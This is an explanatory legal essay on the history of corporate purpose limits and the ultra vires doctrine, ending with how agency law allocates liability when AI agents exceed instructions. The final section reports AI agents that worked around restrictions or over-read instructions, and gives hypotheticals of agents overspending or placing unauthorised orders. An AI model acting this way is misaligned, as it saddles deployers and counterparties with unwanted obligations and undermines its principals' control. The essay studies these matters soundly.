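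Most business charters before 1800 went to companies that provided canals, turnpikes, bridges and other local services. The legislature often gave such a company a monopoly, the right to take land or the authority to set tolls, and expected it to provide the service with private money. The purpose named in the charter therefore set out what the company had to do as well as limiting what it could do. If a company neglected that duty or abused its privileges, the state could bring proceedings called *quo warranto* (Latin for "by what warrant") to revoke its charter. States rarely did so because revocation would end the company, and a town with a badly run bridge did not necessarily want to lose the company that ran it.

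English companies created by royal charter could also lose their charters for breaking the terms, but their contracts remained valid. Since the Sutton's Hospital case in the early seventeenth century, judges had held that such a company could own property and make contracts as freely as an individual. If its charter limited it to trading in wool and it bought wine, the purchase was valid, although the Crown could ask a court to cancel the charter. Robson (1916), in *On Company Law*, quotes a judge explaining that the restriction was part of a bargain between the Crown and the company. Breaking the bargain did not take away the company's legal power to act.

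Courts treated companies created by statute differently. In an 1804 case about an insurance company, Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote that the company had only the powers its act of incorporation gave it. Navarro's *Ultra Vires Reform* dates the first English decision on the doctrine to 1846 and attributes the doctrine's growth in England and the United States to a widespread fear of corporations. A court could apply the doctrine without dissolving the company, by refusing to enforce a contract that exceeded the company's powers, which often hurt the other party more than the company.

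### A railway from Antwerp to Tournai

Britain's Companies Act 1862 let people form a limited company by registering documents, without asking Parliament or the Crown for a charter. One of these documents, the *memorandum of association*, had to state the company's *objects*, the British term for its purposes. Section 12 prevented the company from changing them afterwards.

The objects of the Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company included making, selling and hiring out railway carriages, and working as mechanical engineers and general contractors. Its directors agreed to finance a railway that a contractor named Riche and his brother would build in Belgium, from Antwerp to Tournai. The company later backed out, and Riche sued. The company argued that it had lacked the legal capacity to make the agreement.

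In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co Ltd v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, read the term "general contractors" as covering only contracts connected with mechanical engineering, although a general contractor might well build a railway. Otherwise the term would have let the company make contracts of any kind, even to sell insurance. English courts read general words in powers of attorney in much the same way.

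Riche also argued that the shareholders had approved the contract. In the court below, where the judges had divided equally, Mr Justice Blackburn had sided with Riche. He thought that a corporation could make any contract unless Parliament had taken that power away, and he saw no sign that the 1862 Act had done so. On his view, the objects clause limited only what the directors and a majority of shareholders could do against the wishes of a minority, so it did not prevent a contract that every shareholder approved.

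Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, disagreed. He read the memorandum as stating what the company could do and, by implication, that it could do nothing else. A principal can *ratify* an agent's unauthorised act, meaning approve it afterwards, only if the principal had the power to do that act itself. The ferry company whose manager overspent on an engine could ratify the purchase because it had always had the power to buy an engine. The Ashbury company had no power to finance a Belgian railway, so even a unanimous shareholder vote could not validate the contract. Ratification would also have let the shareholders indirectly give the company a new object, which section 12 forbade.

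The argument from section 12 is the more convincing of the two because it relies on words Parliament had enacted. Apart from that argument, Blackburn's account of corporate capacity was at least as plausible as Cairns's, and it would have spared Riche the loss.

### The coke merchant

Lord Hatherley, another judge in *Ashbury*, explained that the rule was meant to protect shareholders and lenders. Partners in a business risked everything they owned to pay its debts, while shareholders in a limited company risked only what they had agreed to pay for their shares. In return, the company had to tell the public what it would do with its money. Someone who invested £100 in a carriage works could expect the money not to be spent on foreign railways, and so could a bank that lent to the company. Robson, who wanted Canada to keep the rule, similarly wrote that limited liability "has its counterpart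 of limited action".

Anyone could inspect a company's memorandum, so judges treated people who dealt with the company as knowing what was in its public documents, even if they had never seen them. This doctrine is called *constructive notice*.

*The Doctrine of Ultra Vires* (Goldenberg, 1975), a paper on reforming Alberta's company law, describes how the doctrine could harm an ordinary supplier. A company called Jon Beauforte had the legal capacity to make gowns but went into business making veneered panels. A merchant supplied coke to the panel factory, and in 1953 an English court held that the contract was void. The coke could just as well have heated a gown factory, but the company had ordered it on notepaper that described the business as a panel maker. The judge therefore treated the merchant as knowing that the coke was for making panels and that the company had no capacity to make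 them. In such cases, suppliers could recover goods or money only if they could still identify them, which did not help a merchant whose coke had already been burned.

The rule also gave limited help to the creditors it was meant to protect. Suppose a bank made a valid loan to a gown maker and then learned that the company was spending the money on panels. According to Goldenberg, the bank could not use the rule to stop it. Canada's Supreme Court had held in 1884 that a company does not hold its property in trust for its creditors. If the company failed, the bank might still benefit at the expense of another innocent creditor, because claims like the coke merchant's would be void, leaving more money for everyone else.

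Navarro points out that although fear of corporations had encouraged the ultra vires rule, the rule let corporations escape their own contracts. One writer Navarro quotes compared this to the way the law protects children, although companies usually have better legal advice than the people they deal with. In 1966 a Manitoba court let an organisation abandon an agreement to buy land because the organisation lacked the legal capacity to buy any. Courts were less willing to let borrowers avoid repaying a loan by arguing that the lender had no power to make it.

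### "Any other lawful business"

American states had begun to give founders a wider choice of purpose long before *Ashbury*. To save work, legislatures first used standard wording in the charters of similar companies, such as turnpikes. Some states then passed acts that fixed the terms for a whole industry. Later, *general incorporation* acts let founders create a company by filing documents that met the act's requirements, without a legislative vote.

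Connecticut's act of 1837 allowed founders to incorporate without a special charter for manufacturing, mining, quarrying "or any other lawful business". It required them to specify their company's purpose "distinctly and definitely", and prohibited the company from spending its funds on any other. A company formed to make clocks, for example, could not then open a quarry.

Iowa used similarly broad language in 1847, Minnesota in 1858, Oregon in 1862 and Nebraska in 1864. By 1875, most general incorporation statutes were open to all lawful businesses, with exceptions mainly for railroads and banks. New York's 1875 act also excluded insurance. New Jersey's 1876 act allowed companies to form for "any lawful business or purpose whatever".

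Railroads often still needed special charters, and they soon found these too narrow. As routes changed and companies merged, railroads asked for amendments faster than legislatures could pass them. The Pennsylvania Railroad's charter covered only rail transport within Pennsylvania, but its managers wanted to connect a national network. After years of building political influence, they persuaded the legislature to charter a separate holding company (a company that owns shares in others) with general business purposes. The railroad then used this company to buy lines outside the state.

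Accounts of how American company law loosened usually focus on New Jersey, which in the late 1880s gave companies new freedoms, such as owning shares in other companies. Pollman finds that the move to general purpose clauses was already largely under way by then. The dates of the statutes support this, but the statutes mainly show which businesses could incorporate. How easily a company could change business later depended on its own purpose clause, and a broad statute could still require a narrow clause, as Connecticut's did. Pollman acknowledges that historians have not fully traced the change to "any lawful business".

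Today, Delaware law makes the purpose clause almost a formality for the many large companies incorporated there. Under section 102(a)(3) of its General Corporation Law, founders need only state that the company may engage in any lawful act or activity. Under section 124, an act or transfer of property is not invalid merely because the company lacked the capacity or power to carry it out, so outsiders no longer have to check the purpose clause to find out whether they have a contract. A shareholder can still ask a court to stop an unauthorised act, the company can claim its losses from the directors or officers responsible, and the state's attorney general can intervene.

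Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont company, began with an older style of purpose clause, which covered making and selling ice cream, other food and drink, and connected businesses. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Ben & Jerry's adopted the newer standard clause, which allows any lawful act or activity. It also adopted a long statement of its social mission but did not put it in the charter.

### A line of balloons to the moon

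British law continued to require a statement of objects, so lawyers made the statements longer. By the middle of the twentieth century, an objects clause often had thirty or more parts. In an 1890 case about the Crown Bank, the judge asked a barrister whether the bank's objects clause would allow it to run a line of balloons between the earth and the moon, and the barrister admitted that he could not rule it out.

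Judges resisted by treating one item on the list as the company's main object and the others as ways of supporting it. On this reading, a rubber company with a power to deal in shares could use that power only to help its rubber business. Lawyers responded by adding a clause stating that every item should be read independently.

The House of Lords accepted such a clause in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918). Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates had underwritten an oil company's share issue, promising to take any shares that other investors did not buy. This had little to do with rubber or tobacco, but the company's objects included dealing in shares, so the court held that it had the capacity to underwrite the issue. Lord Wrenbury complained that lawyers wrote these lists to "bury beneath a mass of words" what a company really did. But the registrar had accepted the memorandum, and by statute the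 certificate of incorporation was conclusive proof that the company had met the registration requirements.

Lord Parker said in *Cotman v Brougham* that narrow objects reduced the risk to people who bought a company's shares, while wide objects gave more security to people who made contracts with it. The long lists of objects that Lord Wrenbury disliked therefore protected suppliers such as coke merchants.

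*Bell Houses Ltd v City Wall Properties Ltd* (1966) concerned an even wider clause. Bell Houses, a property developer, claimed a fee for introducing City Wall to a source of finance. City Wall replied that it owed nothing because arranging finance was outside Bell Houses' objects. But the objects included any business that "in the opinion of the board of directors" the company could carry on advantageously alongside its others. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Salmon held that the directors' honest opinion was enough, even if it was mistaken. A clause worded this way therefore let directors extend the objects that were supposed to limit them.

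A Canadian court soon adopted the same reasoning, in a case discussed in *Companies-Ultra Vires Doctrine-History and Current Status-Legislative Change*, an *Alberta Law Review* comment. Random Services Corporation had outbid H. & H. Logging at an auction for the right to cut timber on public land. At H. & H.'s request, British Columbia's attorney general asked a court to declare the timber contract void. Random Services' objects ranged from trucking to accountancy and did not mention logging, but they allowed any other business that the company "may consider" convenient to combine with these. The trial judge required a real connection between logging and the listed businesses. In 1967 the appeal court reversed the decision, holding that the company's own view was enough.

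The comment predicted that ultra vires would be dead once other companies copied this wording, and that shareholders and creditors would lose nearly all the protection it gave them. Much of Canada already managed without the rule. In 1916 the Privy Council had held that an Ontario company created by a document under the province's Great Seal had the capacity of a natural person, like the old royal charter companies. This alarmed Robson, who thought that shareholders in such companies would be surprised to learn that their directors could carry on any business they pleased, and that the power to cancel a charter would be useless to a lender whose security was in danger. Yet half a century later, five provinces and the federal government still created such companies. This suggests that his fears were exaggerated, though it doesn't prove that investors in them were safe.

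The doctrine lasted longer in England than predicted. Introductions Ltd had taken up pig breeding, which its objects did not cover, and had borrowed money from a lender that knew about the pig business. In a case reported in 1970, the Court of Appeal held that the lender could not enforce the loan. The objects clause expressly allowed borrowing, but the court reasoned that a company borrows for some further purpose, and this company had no capacity to breed pigs.

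### Parliament protects outsiders

British reformers had wanted to remove this risk for decades. In 1945 the Cohen Committee, appointed by the government to review company law, recommended that a company should have the same powers as an individual in its dealings with outsiders. The objects clause would work only as a contract between the company and its shareholders. Parliament left this proposal out of the Companies Act 1947. In 1962 the Jenkins Committee recommended replacing constructive notice but keeping the ultra vires doctrine.

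The change came through the European Community's first company law directive, adopted in 1968, which required member states to hold companies to their directors' acts even if these fell outside the objects. States could make an exception for outsiders who knew, or must have known, that an act was outside the objects. Publishing the company's constitution was not enough to prove this, so the directive rejected constructive notice. Ultra vires was unusual on the Continent, and Navarro notes that German law had no such doctrine. As Britain prepared to join the Community, Parliament implemented the directive in section 9 of the European Communities Act 1972. That section protected people who dealt with a company in good faith, if the directors had decided on the transaction.

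The Companies Act 1989 went further and stopped anyone from challenging a company's act on the ground that the company lacked capacity under its memorandum. Section 39 of the Companies Act 2006 keeps this rule, and section 40 protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith from limits on the directors' powers. The 2006 Act also ended the requirement to state objects. Under section 31, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles of association (its internal rules) specifically restrict them.

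These sections would reverse the result in *Ashbury*. If a company's articles still confined it to making railway carriages and its directors agreed to finance a railway abroad, a contractor who had dealt with them in good faith could enforce the agreement. The directors would still owe the company a duty to obey the restriction, because it is part of the company's constitution.

### Why the limit weakened

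Special charters, companies tied to one business and void contracts did not all disappear for the same reason. Corruption is a good explanation for the end of special charters. Critics complained that companies used politicians among their shareholders to win favours and block competitors. General incorporation removed much of the problem by offering everyone the same terms, and states eventually wrote bans on special charters into their constitutions.

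But a state could fight corruption without letting companies have vague purposes. In 1837, Connecticut let companies incorporate without a vote of the legislature but still held each one to its stated business. Britain's strictest decision came after Parliament had opened registration to everyone. Still, general incorporation may have weakened purpose limits indirectly. Goldenberg argues that once founders can choose a company's powers themselves, it makes little sense to treat the company as having only the powers its creator gave it.

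A better explanation for why companies stopped binding themselves to one purpose is that they wanted to be free to change business. The Pennsylvania Railroad spent years getting around its charter. Railroads were unusually large and well connected, so their behaviour is weak evidence about ordinary firms. But the British lists of objects suggest that many smaller companies wanted the same freedom, and the gown maker and the pig breeder changed business even though they lacked it.

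Investors may also have had less reason to object. Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler, whose work Pollman draws on, argue that the shareholders of many early American companies were also their customers. Farmers and merchants might buy shares in a turnpike company because they needed the road. If the company moved into banking, or a competitor took control of it, they could lose a service that dividends would not replace. A purpose clause helped protect them. Shareholders who want only a profit have less reason to care what business the company is in.

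This account fits the timing, because manufacturing companies owned by outside investors multiplied in the same period as general incorporation. It is less convincing as a complete explanation, since people who want only a profit still care about risk. The fur workers' trustees wanted only a return from Grace Capital, but they still limited how much it could invest in shares. In 1918 Lord Parker thought that one purpose of an objects clause was to tell investors how the company would use their money. Perhaps later shareholders found it easier to limit their risk by spreading their money over many companies, but the timing alone cannot show this.

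In Britain, the most visible damage to the rule came from the way lawyers drafted objects clauses. But lawyers wrote these clauses because their clients wanted more freedom, and the clauses worked only because judges reluctantly enforced them. The drafting also made later reforms easier to accept. By 1972 a well-advised company could already do almost anything, so its shareholders lost little when Parliament protected outsiders. The rule had become a risk mainly to people who dealt with badly advised companies. Navarro quotes an American textbook that treated a genuine ultra vires question under a modern charter as a sign of poor drafting.

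Unfairness to outsiders best explains why the law stopped treating contracts outside a company's purposes as void. Goldenberg reported general agreement among reformers that the doctrine should no longer apply against third parties. The statutes also fit this explanation, since Delaware and Britain both protect the outsider's contract but leave the company and its shareholders with remedies against directors who exceed its purposes. Legislators who only wanted to free managers would have had little reason to keep those remedies. Complaints about unfairness did not move Parliament quickly, however, and it acted only when it had to comply with European law, 27 years after the Cohen report.

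Competition between American states is the least likely explanation for how the change started. The broad statutes of 1837 to 1864 came too early for New Jersey's reforms to have caused them. Daniel Crane, a law professor whom Pollman cites, dates the states' efforts to attract companies to the years after the Civil War, so competition could have influenced the acts of 1875 and 1876. Competition probably mattered more for later freedoms, such as letting companies own shares in one another. British companies can now have unrestricted objects too, although Britain had a single Companies Act and no rival states.

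## What still limits companies, charities and public bodies

British founders can still restrict their company's objects, although few now do. Suppose the ferry company's articles confine it to running ferries, and its directors want to buy a vineyard for £2 million. A seller who dealt in good faith could enforce the contract, but the directors would be breaching a duty, and a shareholder might be able to stop them. Charities and public bodies face tighter limits, which cost banks hundreds of millions of pounds in the 1990s.

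### What shareholders can still do

*Companies Act 2006, Section 171* (2006) requires directors to follow the company's constitution and to use their powers only for the purposes for which they were given. The oil company directors in the Eclairs litigation broke the second requirement. According to the official notes to *Section 171*, the constitution includes the articles, decisions made under them, and other decisions that the law treats as the company's own, such as an informal agreement among all the shareholders.

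A shareholder who hears about the vineyard early enough can ask a court to stop the purchase. Section 40(4) of the Act, under the heading *Capacity of company and power of directors to bind it* (2006), preserves this right, except against an act that fulfils a legal obligation the company already has, so the shareholder can't stop the purchase once the directors have signed a binding contract. Since shareholders seldom hear about a deal before the directors sign it, the right is probably more useful against a planned change of business than against a single purchase.

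Section 40 also presumes that the seller acted in good faith, and knowing that the purchase exceeded the directors' powers is not enough on its own to prove bad faith. But if one of the directors owns the vineyard, the company can usually cancel the purchase under section 41. Whether or not it does, that director and any others who authorised the deal must hand over their gains and cover the company's losses.

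Section 124 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* gives shareholders more help than British law does. It still lets shareholders, the company and the attorney general rely on a lack of capacity in court. The court can set aside a contract the company has already signed, if all the parties to the contract are before it and it thinks the order fair. It can award the vineyard's seller compensation for losses such as wasted legal fees, but not for the profit the seller expected. The attorney general can also ask a court to dissolve the company.

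A shareholder must ask for the right remedy. A post on Widener Law's blog discusses a merger that directors approved in violation of their company's charter. The shareholder who sued had not asked the court to stop the merger, so the court held that section 124 prevented any later challenge to the merger's validity. The claim against the directors for breach of duty could still go ahead.

### From capacity to authority

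English judges were already narrowing the ultra vires rule before Parliament abolished most of it. In *Rolled Steel v British Steel* (1986), Rolled Steel Products had guaranteed another company's debts to British Steel. The guarantee did not benefit Rolled Steel, but its director Mr Shenkman had an interest in the other company and had personally guaranteed some of its debts. Because of that interest, he should not have counted towards the minimum attendance at the board meeting that approved the guarantee. British Steel knew about the irregularity.

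The trial judge held that the guarantee was ultra vires and void. The Court of Appeal held that Rolled Steel had the capacity to give it, even for an improper purpose, because the company's constitution allowed it to give guarantees. But the court agreed that British Steel could not enforce the guarantee, because the directors had lacked authority and British Steel could not rely on a board decision that it knew was irregular.

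The change of reasoning made no difference to British Steel, but under the new reasoning a lender that knew nothing of the irregularity could usually have enforced the guarantee. After this decision, the question about a deal made for an improper purpose was much the same as in the example of the grocery manager's sugar, namely what the outsider had reason to believe.

### The word "lawful"

Even the broadest American purpose clauses limit a company to lawful business. Kent Greenfield, a law professor at Boston College, argued in 2001 that a company chartered only for lawful business has no power to break the law. On this view, an illegal act is ultra vires and a shareholder can sue to stop it. He hoped this would help when a company did wrong abroad and the local authorities could not or would not act.

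BC Law Magazine's *Novel Theory Gets Its Day in Court* describes the first attempt to apply the theory to violations of international law. In 2012 a Louisiana public pension fund sued the chocolate maker Hershey for access to its records, alleging that the board had involved the company in the use of forced child labour on West African cocoa farms. In March 2014 a Delaware judge allowed the case to continue because the fund had shown a credible basis for inferring wrongdoing.

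The magazine, which Greenfield's own law school publishes, reported this result favorably, but the ruling gives the theory only modest support because a credible suspicion is much less than proof. Even the article left open whether Delaware's courts would accept the theory.

Under Delaware law, directors may not break the law for profit. *The Delaware Way*, an article on the state's corporate law website, derives this rule from the typical charter, which permits only lawful business by lawful means. Like Greenfield, a casebook on the teaching platform H2O classes a policy of illegal activity as ultra vires. It also treats lawbreaking as disloyalty to the shareholders and notes that a charter cannot excuse directors from liability for knowingly breaking the law.

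In *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause*, Pollman links the word "lawful" to directors' duty of good faith. Directors must not choose to break the law, and under the *Caremark* doctrine they must also make a good-faith effort to set up a system for the board to monitor the company's compliance. For example, the directors of a food company who made no effort to monitor contamination could be in breach even if they never ordered anything illegal.

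These duties have been hard to enforce. Pollman (2019) reported in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* that only a handful of oversight claims had survived a motion to dismiss in more than a decade. She concluded that the duty to obey the law mainly helped to make corporate law look legitimate. An essay on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance convincingly argues that enforcement is weak because the duty protects society but shareholders hold the right to enforce it, and they may know little about the lawbreaking and may profit from it. In a later article, Pollman found that Delaware's courts had become more willing to let such claims proceed, in cases about food safety and drug trials.

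Companies can also escape Delaware's rules by reincorporating elsewhere. According to *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026), Nevada and the Cayman Islands have effectively eliminated directors' duty to monitor compliance, and have made it difficult for shareholders to sue even directors who break the law intentionally. The social media company X moved from Delaware to Nevada in 2023, and the brain implant company Neuralink followed in 2024. Regulators and prosecutors can still pursue companies incorporated in these places, and the essay recommends that they watch such companies more closely.

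### Companies that choose a purpose

Some American companies now voluntarily put a specific purpose back into their charters. A *benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public benefit. Many states have adopted a model law, drafted by the nonprofit B Lab, that requires a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Delaware also requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit.

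These clauses are meant to stop directors from treating profit as the company's only aim. They restrict the choice of business less than the old purpose clauses did. A company committed to improving human health could switch from making medicines to running gyms, which a nineteenth-century medicine maker often could not have done.

A charter is harder to change than a mission statement like the one Ben & Jerry's adopted, because both the directors and the shareholders must approve the change. This helps protect the mission if a new chief executive loses interest in it, but not if most of the shareholders do. Pollman also acknowledges that many of these charter clauses are too vague to give much direction.

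### A council's bets on interest rates

The strict form of ultra vires lasted much longer for English councils than for companies. The leading case concerned *interest-rate swaps*, contracts in which two parties pay each other interest on the same imaginary loan, usually one at a fixed rate and the other at a variable rate. Suppose a council agrees to receive 9 per cent on £10 million and pay the market rate. It gains £100,000 a year if the market rate is 8 per cent, but loses £600,000 if it is 15 per cent.

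By March 1989, the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham had borrowed £390 million but had made swaps on imaginary loans of more than £6 billion. It was betting that interest rates would fall, but they rose from about 8 to 15 per cent in ten months. A council could also arrange a swap so that it received money at the start, which was appealing because the government had capped local taxes. In *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996), a House of Lords case, Lord Goff explained that these payments escaped the legal controls on councils' finances.

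In 1988 an employee at Goldman Sachs noticed that all the borough's swaps with the bank were bets in the same direction and called the Audit Commission, which appointed councils' auditors. The borough's auditor, Tony Hazell, then asked the courts to declare the swaps unlawful.

In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991), Lord Templeman held that a council can do only what is "expressly or impliedly authorised by Parliament". The banks conceded that councils could not speculate, but argued that the power to borrow implied a power to manage the interest on the debt. The argument was strong because an interest rate swap can turn an unpredictable interest bill into a fixed one, and the Court of Appeal had accepted it for some of the swaps. The House of Lords rejected it and held that no council had the power to enter into any swap. Parliament had regulated council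 borrowing in detail without mentioning swaps, although it had expressly allowed building societies to use them.

The decision affected many other councils, because 137 had used swaps, most of them apparently with care. It arguably helped Hammersmith most, because Hammersmith had made the largest bets. Since the contracts were void, each side could try to recover what it had paid, and the courts spent years working out the details. The banks wrote off an estimated £600 million.

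Parliament had already protected people who made ordinary loans to councils. On the day of the judgment, the government noted in a written reply (Hansard, 1991) that a lender does not have to ask whether a council has the power to borrow, and is entitled to repayment. The banks lobbied for a law to validate the swaps too, but the government refused.

The result was harsh on banks that had dealt with careful councils, but it was less unfair than the result for the merchant who sold coke to the panel maker. The limits on councils were in public statutes, and banks could afford lawyers to read them. If the swaps had been valid, Hammersmith's residents would have had to pay for enormous bets that even their elected councillors apparently knew little about.

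English councils now have more freedom. Waller and Dorling, in *Interest rate swaps*, discuss a more recent swap by Plymouth City Council and ask what has changed since *Hazell*. The change is probably due in part to the Localism Act 2011, which gives councils a general power to do anything that individuals can do, subject to some restrictions. Other public bodies can still lack the capacity to make some contracts. Goudie (2020), in *Ultra Vires*, notes a High Court decision that a college's contract was beyond its powers because it was a finance lease, which is a form of borrowing.

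### A Dutch landlord and an Italian city

Banks can face the same problem with foreign public bodies. The swap contracts are often governed by English law, but English courts apply the body's home law to decide whether it had the capacity to make them.

In *Credit Suisse v Vestia* (2014), the bank claimed €83,196,829 from Vestia, a Dutch housing association. It had ended their derivative contracts because Vestia had failed to provide the security it owed. The High Court accepted that under Dutch law Vestia had the capacity only to hedge, that is, to use derivatives to reduce the risk on its own debts. Some of the contracts were speculative and therefore beyond its capacity.

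Vestia still could not escape the trades. It had made them under a master agreement, which was valid because Vestia could also use it for hedging. In that agreement Vestia had stated that it had the capacity to make the trades, and the judge held it to that statement. This weakens the protection considerably, because a bank can put such a statement in its standard contract. Such a statement would probably not have helped the banks in *Hazell*, since a body that cannot make any swaps also cannot make a valid master agreement for them.

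Venice made two swaps with Italian banks in December 2007. According to McMeel's *Unjust enrichment in England and Wales*, they replaced an earlier swap with Bear Stearns and were part of a restructuring of the city's debt, known as the Rialto bonds. In 2022 the High Court held both swaps void, relying on a 2020 decision of Italy's Supreme Court about the town of Cattolica. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court described this as the first English decision to find derivatives void because of Italian rules, mainly a ban on speculative swaps by local authorities.

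In December 2023 the Court of Appeal reversed this in *Banca Intesa Sanpaolo SpA v Comune di Venezia* (2023), so the swaps bound the city. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Venice swaps decision sunk by Court of Appeal (Banca Intesa v Venezia)* (2024), the court found that the swaps were hedges and did not amount to borrowing in breach of the Italian constitution.

English judges therefore disagreed about whether the same two contracts were hedges or speculation. A rule that permits only hedging lets a careful city protect itself from rising interest rates, but a bank may wait sixteen years to learn whether its contract is valid. The ban in *Hazell* was much easier to apply, but it ruled out sensible swaps as well as reckless ones.

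### Charities

When Parliament abolished most of the capacity rule for British companies, it kept part of it for charities. Suppose a charitable company's constitution forbids it to sell its playing field, worth £1 million, but the directors sell it anyway. Under section 42 of the Companies Act, a buyer who knows the seller is a charity is protected only if they pay the full price and do not know the sale is forbidden. A buyer who knew the seller was a charity and paid only £600,000 could therefore lose the field. If that buyer had already resold it at full price to someone unaware of the problem, the new owner could keep it.

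A charity has no shareholders to enforce its purpose, so in the United States this is largely the job of state attorneys general. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended this control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

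Under the restructuring completed in October 2025, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, Delaware's version of the benefit corporation. The nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, did not object but obtained several commitments, including that the company's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and that a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model. California's attorney general also agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

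A benefit corporation's shareholders can normally vote to change its purpose, so the nonprofit's continued control protects the mission better than the new charter alone would. But that protection depends on whether the nonprofit's directors are willing to overrule the company, and nearly all of them also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring.

### Why the limits survived here

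Councils, charities and housing associations hold money for a public or charitable purpose, and they have no owners who can sell their shares and leave. A shareholder who objects to a ferry company owning a vineyard can often sell, but a Hammersmith resident could have avoided the council's losses only by moving house. Donors usually cannot take back their gifts.

Profit cannot replace a charity's stated purpose. If a railway carriage maker earns a good return from a Belgian railway, its shareholders may be happy, but a cancer charity that makes money trading gold helps people with cancer only if it spends the money on them. If the charity's directors could change its purpose freely, nobody could tell from the accounts whether they had done a good job.

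These similarities explain why someone should be able to enforce the purpose, but they do not show that contracts outside it must be void. Ontario's companies, for example, long had the capacity of a natural person, but the government could cancel their charters. An attorney general could supervise a charity in the same way and let innocent outsiders keep their contracts. Section 42 already protects those who pay the full price. The case for making a contract void is stronger when the other party is a bank that could have checked the limits and the loss would otherwise fall on taxpayers.

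## What agency law says about an AI agent that exceeds its instructions

Hammersmith council had no power to make its swaps, but it was a legal person with its own money, so the banks could still sue it to recover what they had paid. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot consent to act for anyone, owe a duty or pay compensation. When it exceeds its instructions, the law generally treats its actions as those of whoever was using it. This is fairly convenient for outsiders but leaves the deployer with most of the risk.

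### An instrument of its user

Under section 1.04 of the third Restatement of Agency, only a person can be a principal or an agent. The term covers individuals, organisations, government bodies and anything else with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe obligations. The official comments exclude computer programs, which they describe as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, its user is in the same position as if any other equipment had failed.

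*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail and spend no more than $100. A human agent who spends $150 without authority has to pay the extra $50. An AI agent has nothing to pay with, so the user bears the loss unless the carrier or the software company has to refund it.

### Contracts that no human has read

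The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, uses the term *electronic agent* for a program that acts without human review. The term is misleading, because the drafters' comments treat such a program as a tool, not as an agent in the legal sense. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing.

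In the earlier example of the AI agent that accepted a two-year contract for office supplies, Section 14 stops the deployer from escaping the contract merely because nobody in the office had read it. The section leaves most other questions, including what happens when the software does something bizarre, to ordinary contract law.

The United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 for countries to enact. It has no legal force until they do. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. A party cannot avoid this attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. Under Article 10, a party cannot excuse a breach of the law merely because it used an automated system.

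Article 8, which countries can leave out, protects the user in some cases. The other party cannot rely on an action if two conditions are met:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The two-year contract would probably bind the deployer under these rules. Someone who tells software not to overspend could reasonably expect it to accept a discount, and the supplier had no reason to think otherwise. But a supplier could not hold the deployer to an AI agent's order for 40,000 toner cartridges if it had filled the office's earlier orders of four a month. The deployer could not have expected such an order, and the supplier should have realised that.

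The model law seems to treat outsiders slightly better than agency law does. Suppose a junior clerk with no purchasing role orders a £6,000 coffee machine from a seller who has never dealt with the office. The seller has only the clerk's word, so the employer is probably not bound. If an AI agent places the same order, article 7 makes it the deployer's own act. The deployer might show that the order was unexpected, but article 8 would not help the deployer because the seller had no way of knowing that.

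Businesses that trade with each other regularly can agree on different rules in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft standard terms for this purpose, although the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. Such a contract can spread the risk of a mistake more sensibly than a general rule can, but it does not help a seller who deals with an AI agent for the first time.

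Deployers may also find it harder to claim that their software surprised them. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported cases in which AI agents had interpreted routine instructions too broadly or worked around a restriction. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that deployers ought to know about this kind of harm once such incidents have been published. In negligence law, a defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm that occurred, but not exactly how it would happen. The paper concludes that a responsible director could not approve an AI agent without some means of limiting and revoking its authority.

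Their paper promotes a registration system they designed, but its argument about foreseeability relies on well-established cases. That argument should not make article 8 meaningless, though, because a deployer who knows that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions still has no reason to expect an order for 40,000 toner cartridges.

### A refund from Air Canada

The best-known decision about a company's responsibility for its AI system is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of their ticket date, but the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept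 applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights to Toronto and back and applied for the reduction within a week, but did not get it.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

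The result seems right, but the case is weak support for any general rule about AI agents. It came from a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada defended it poorly, providing no information about how the chatbot worked and failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas an AI agent might have bought the tickets.

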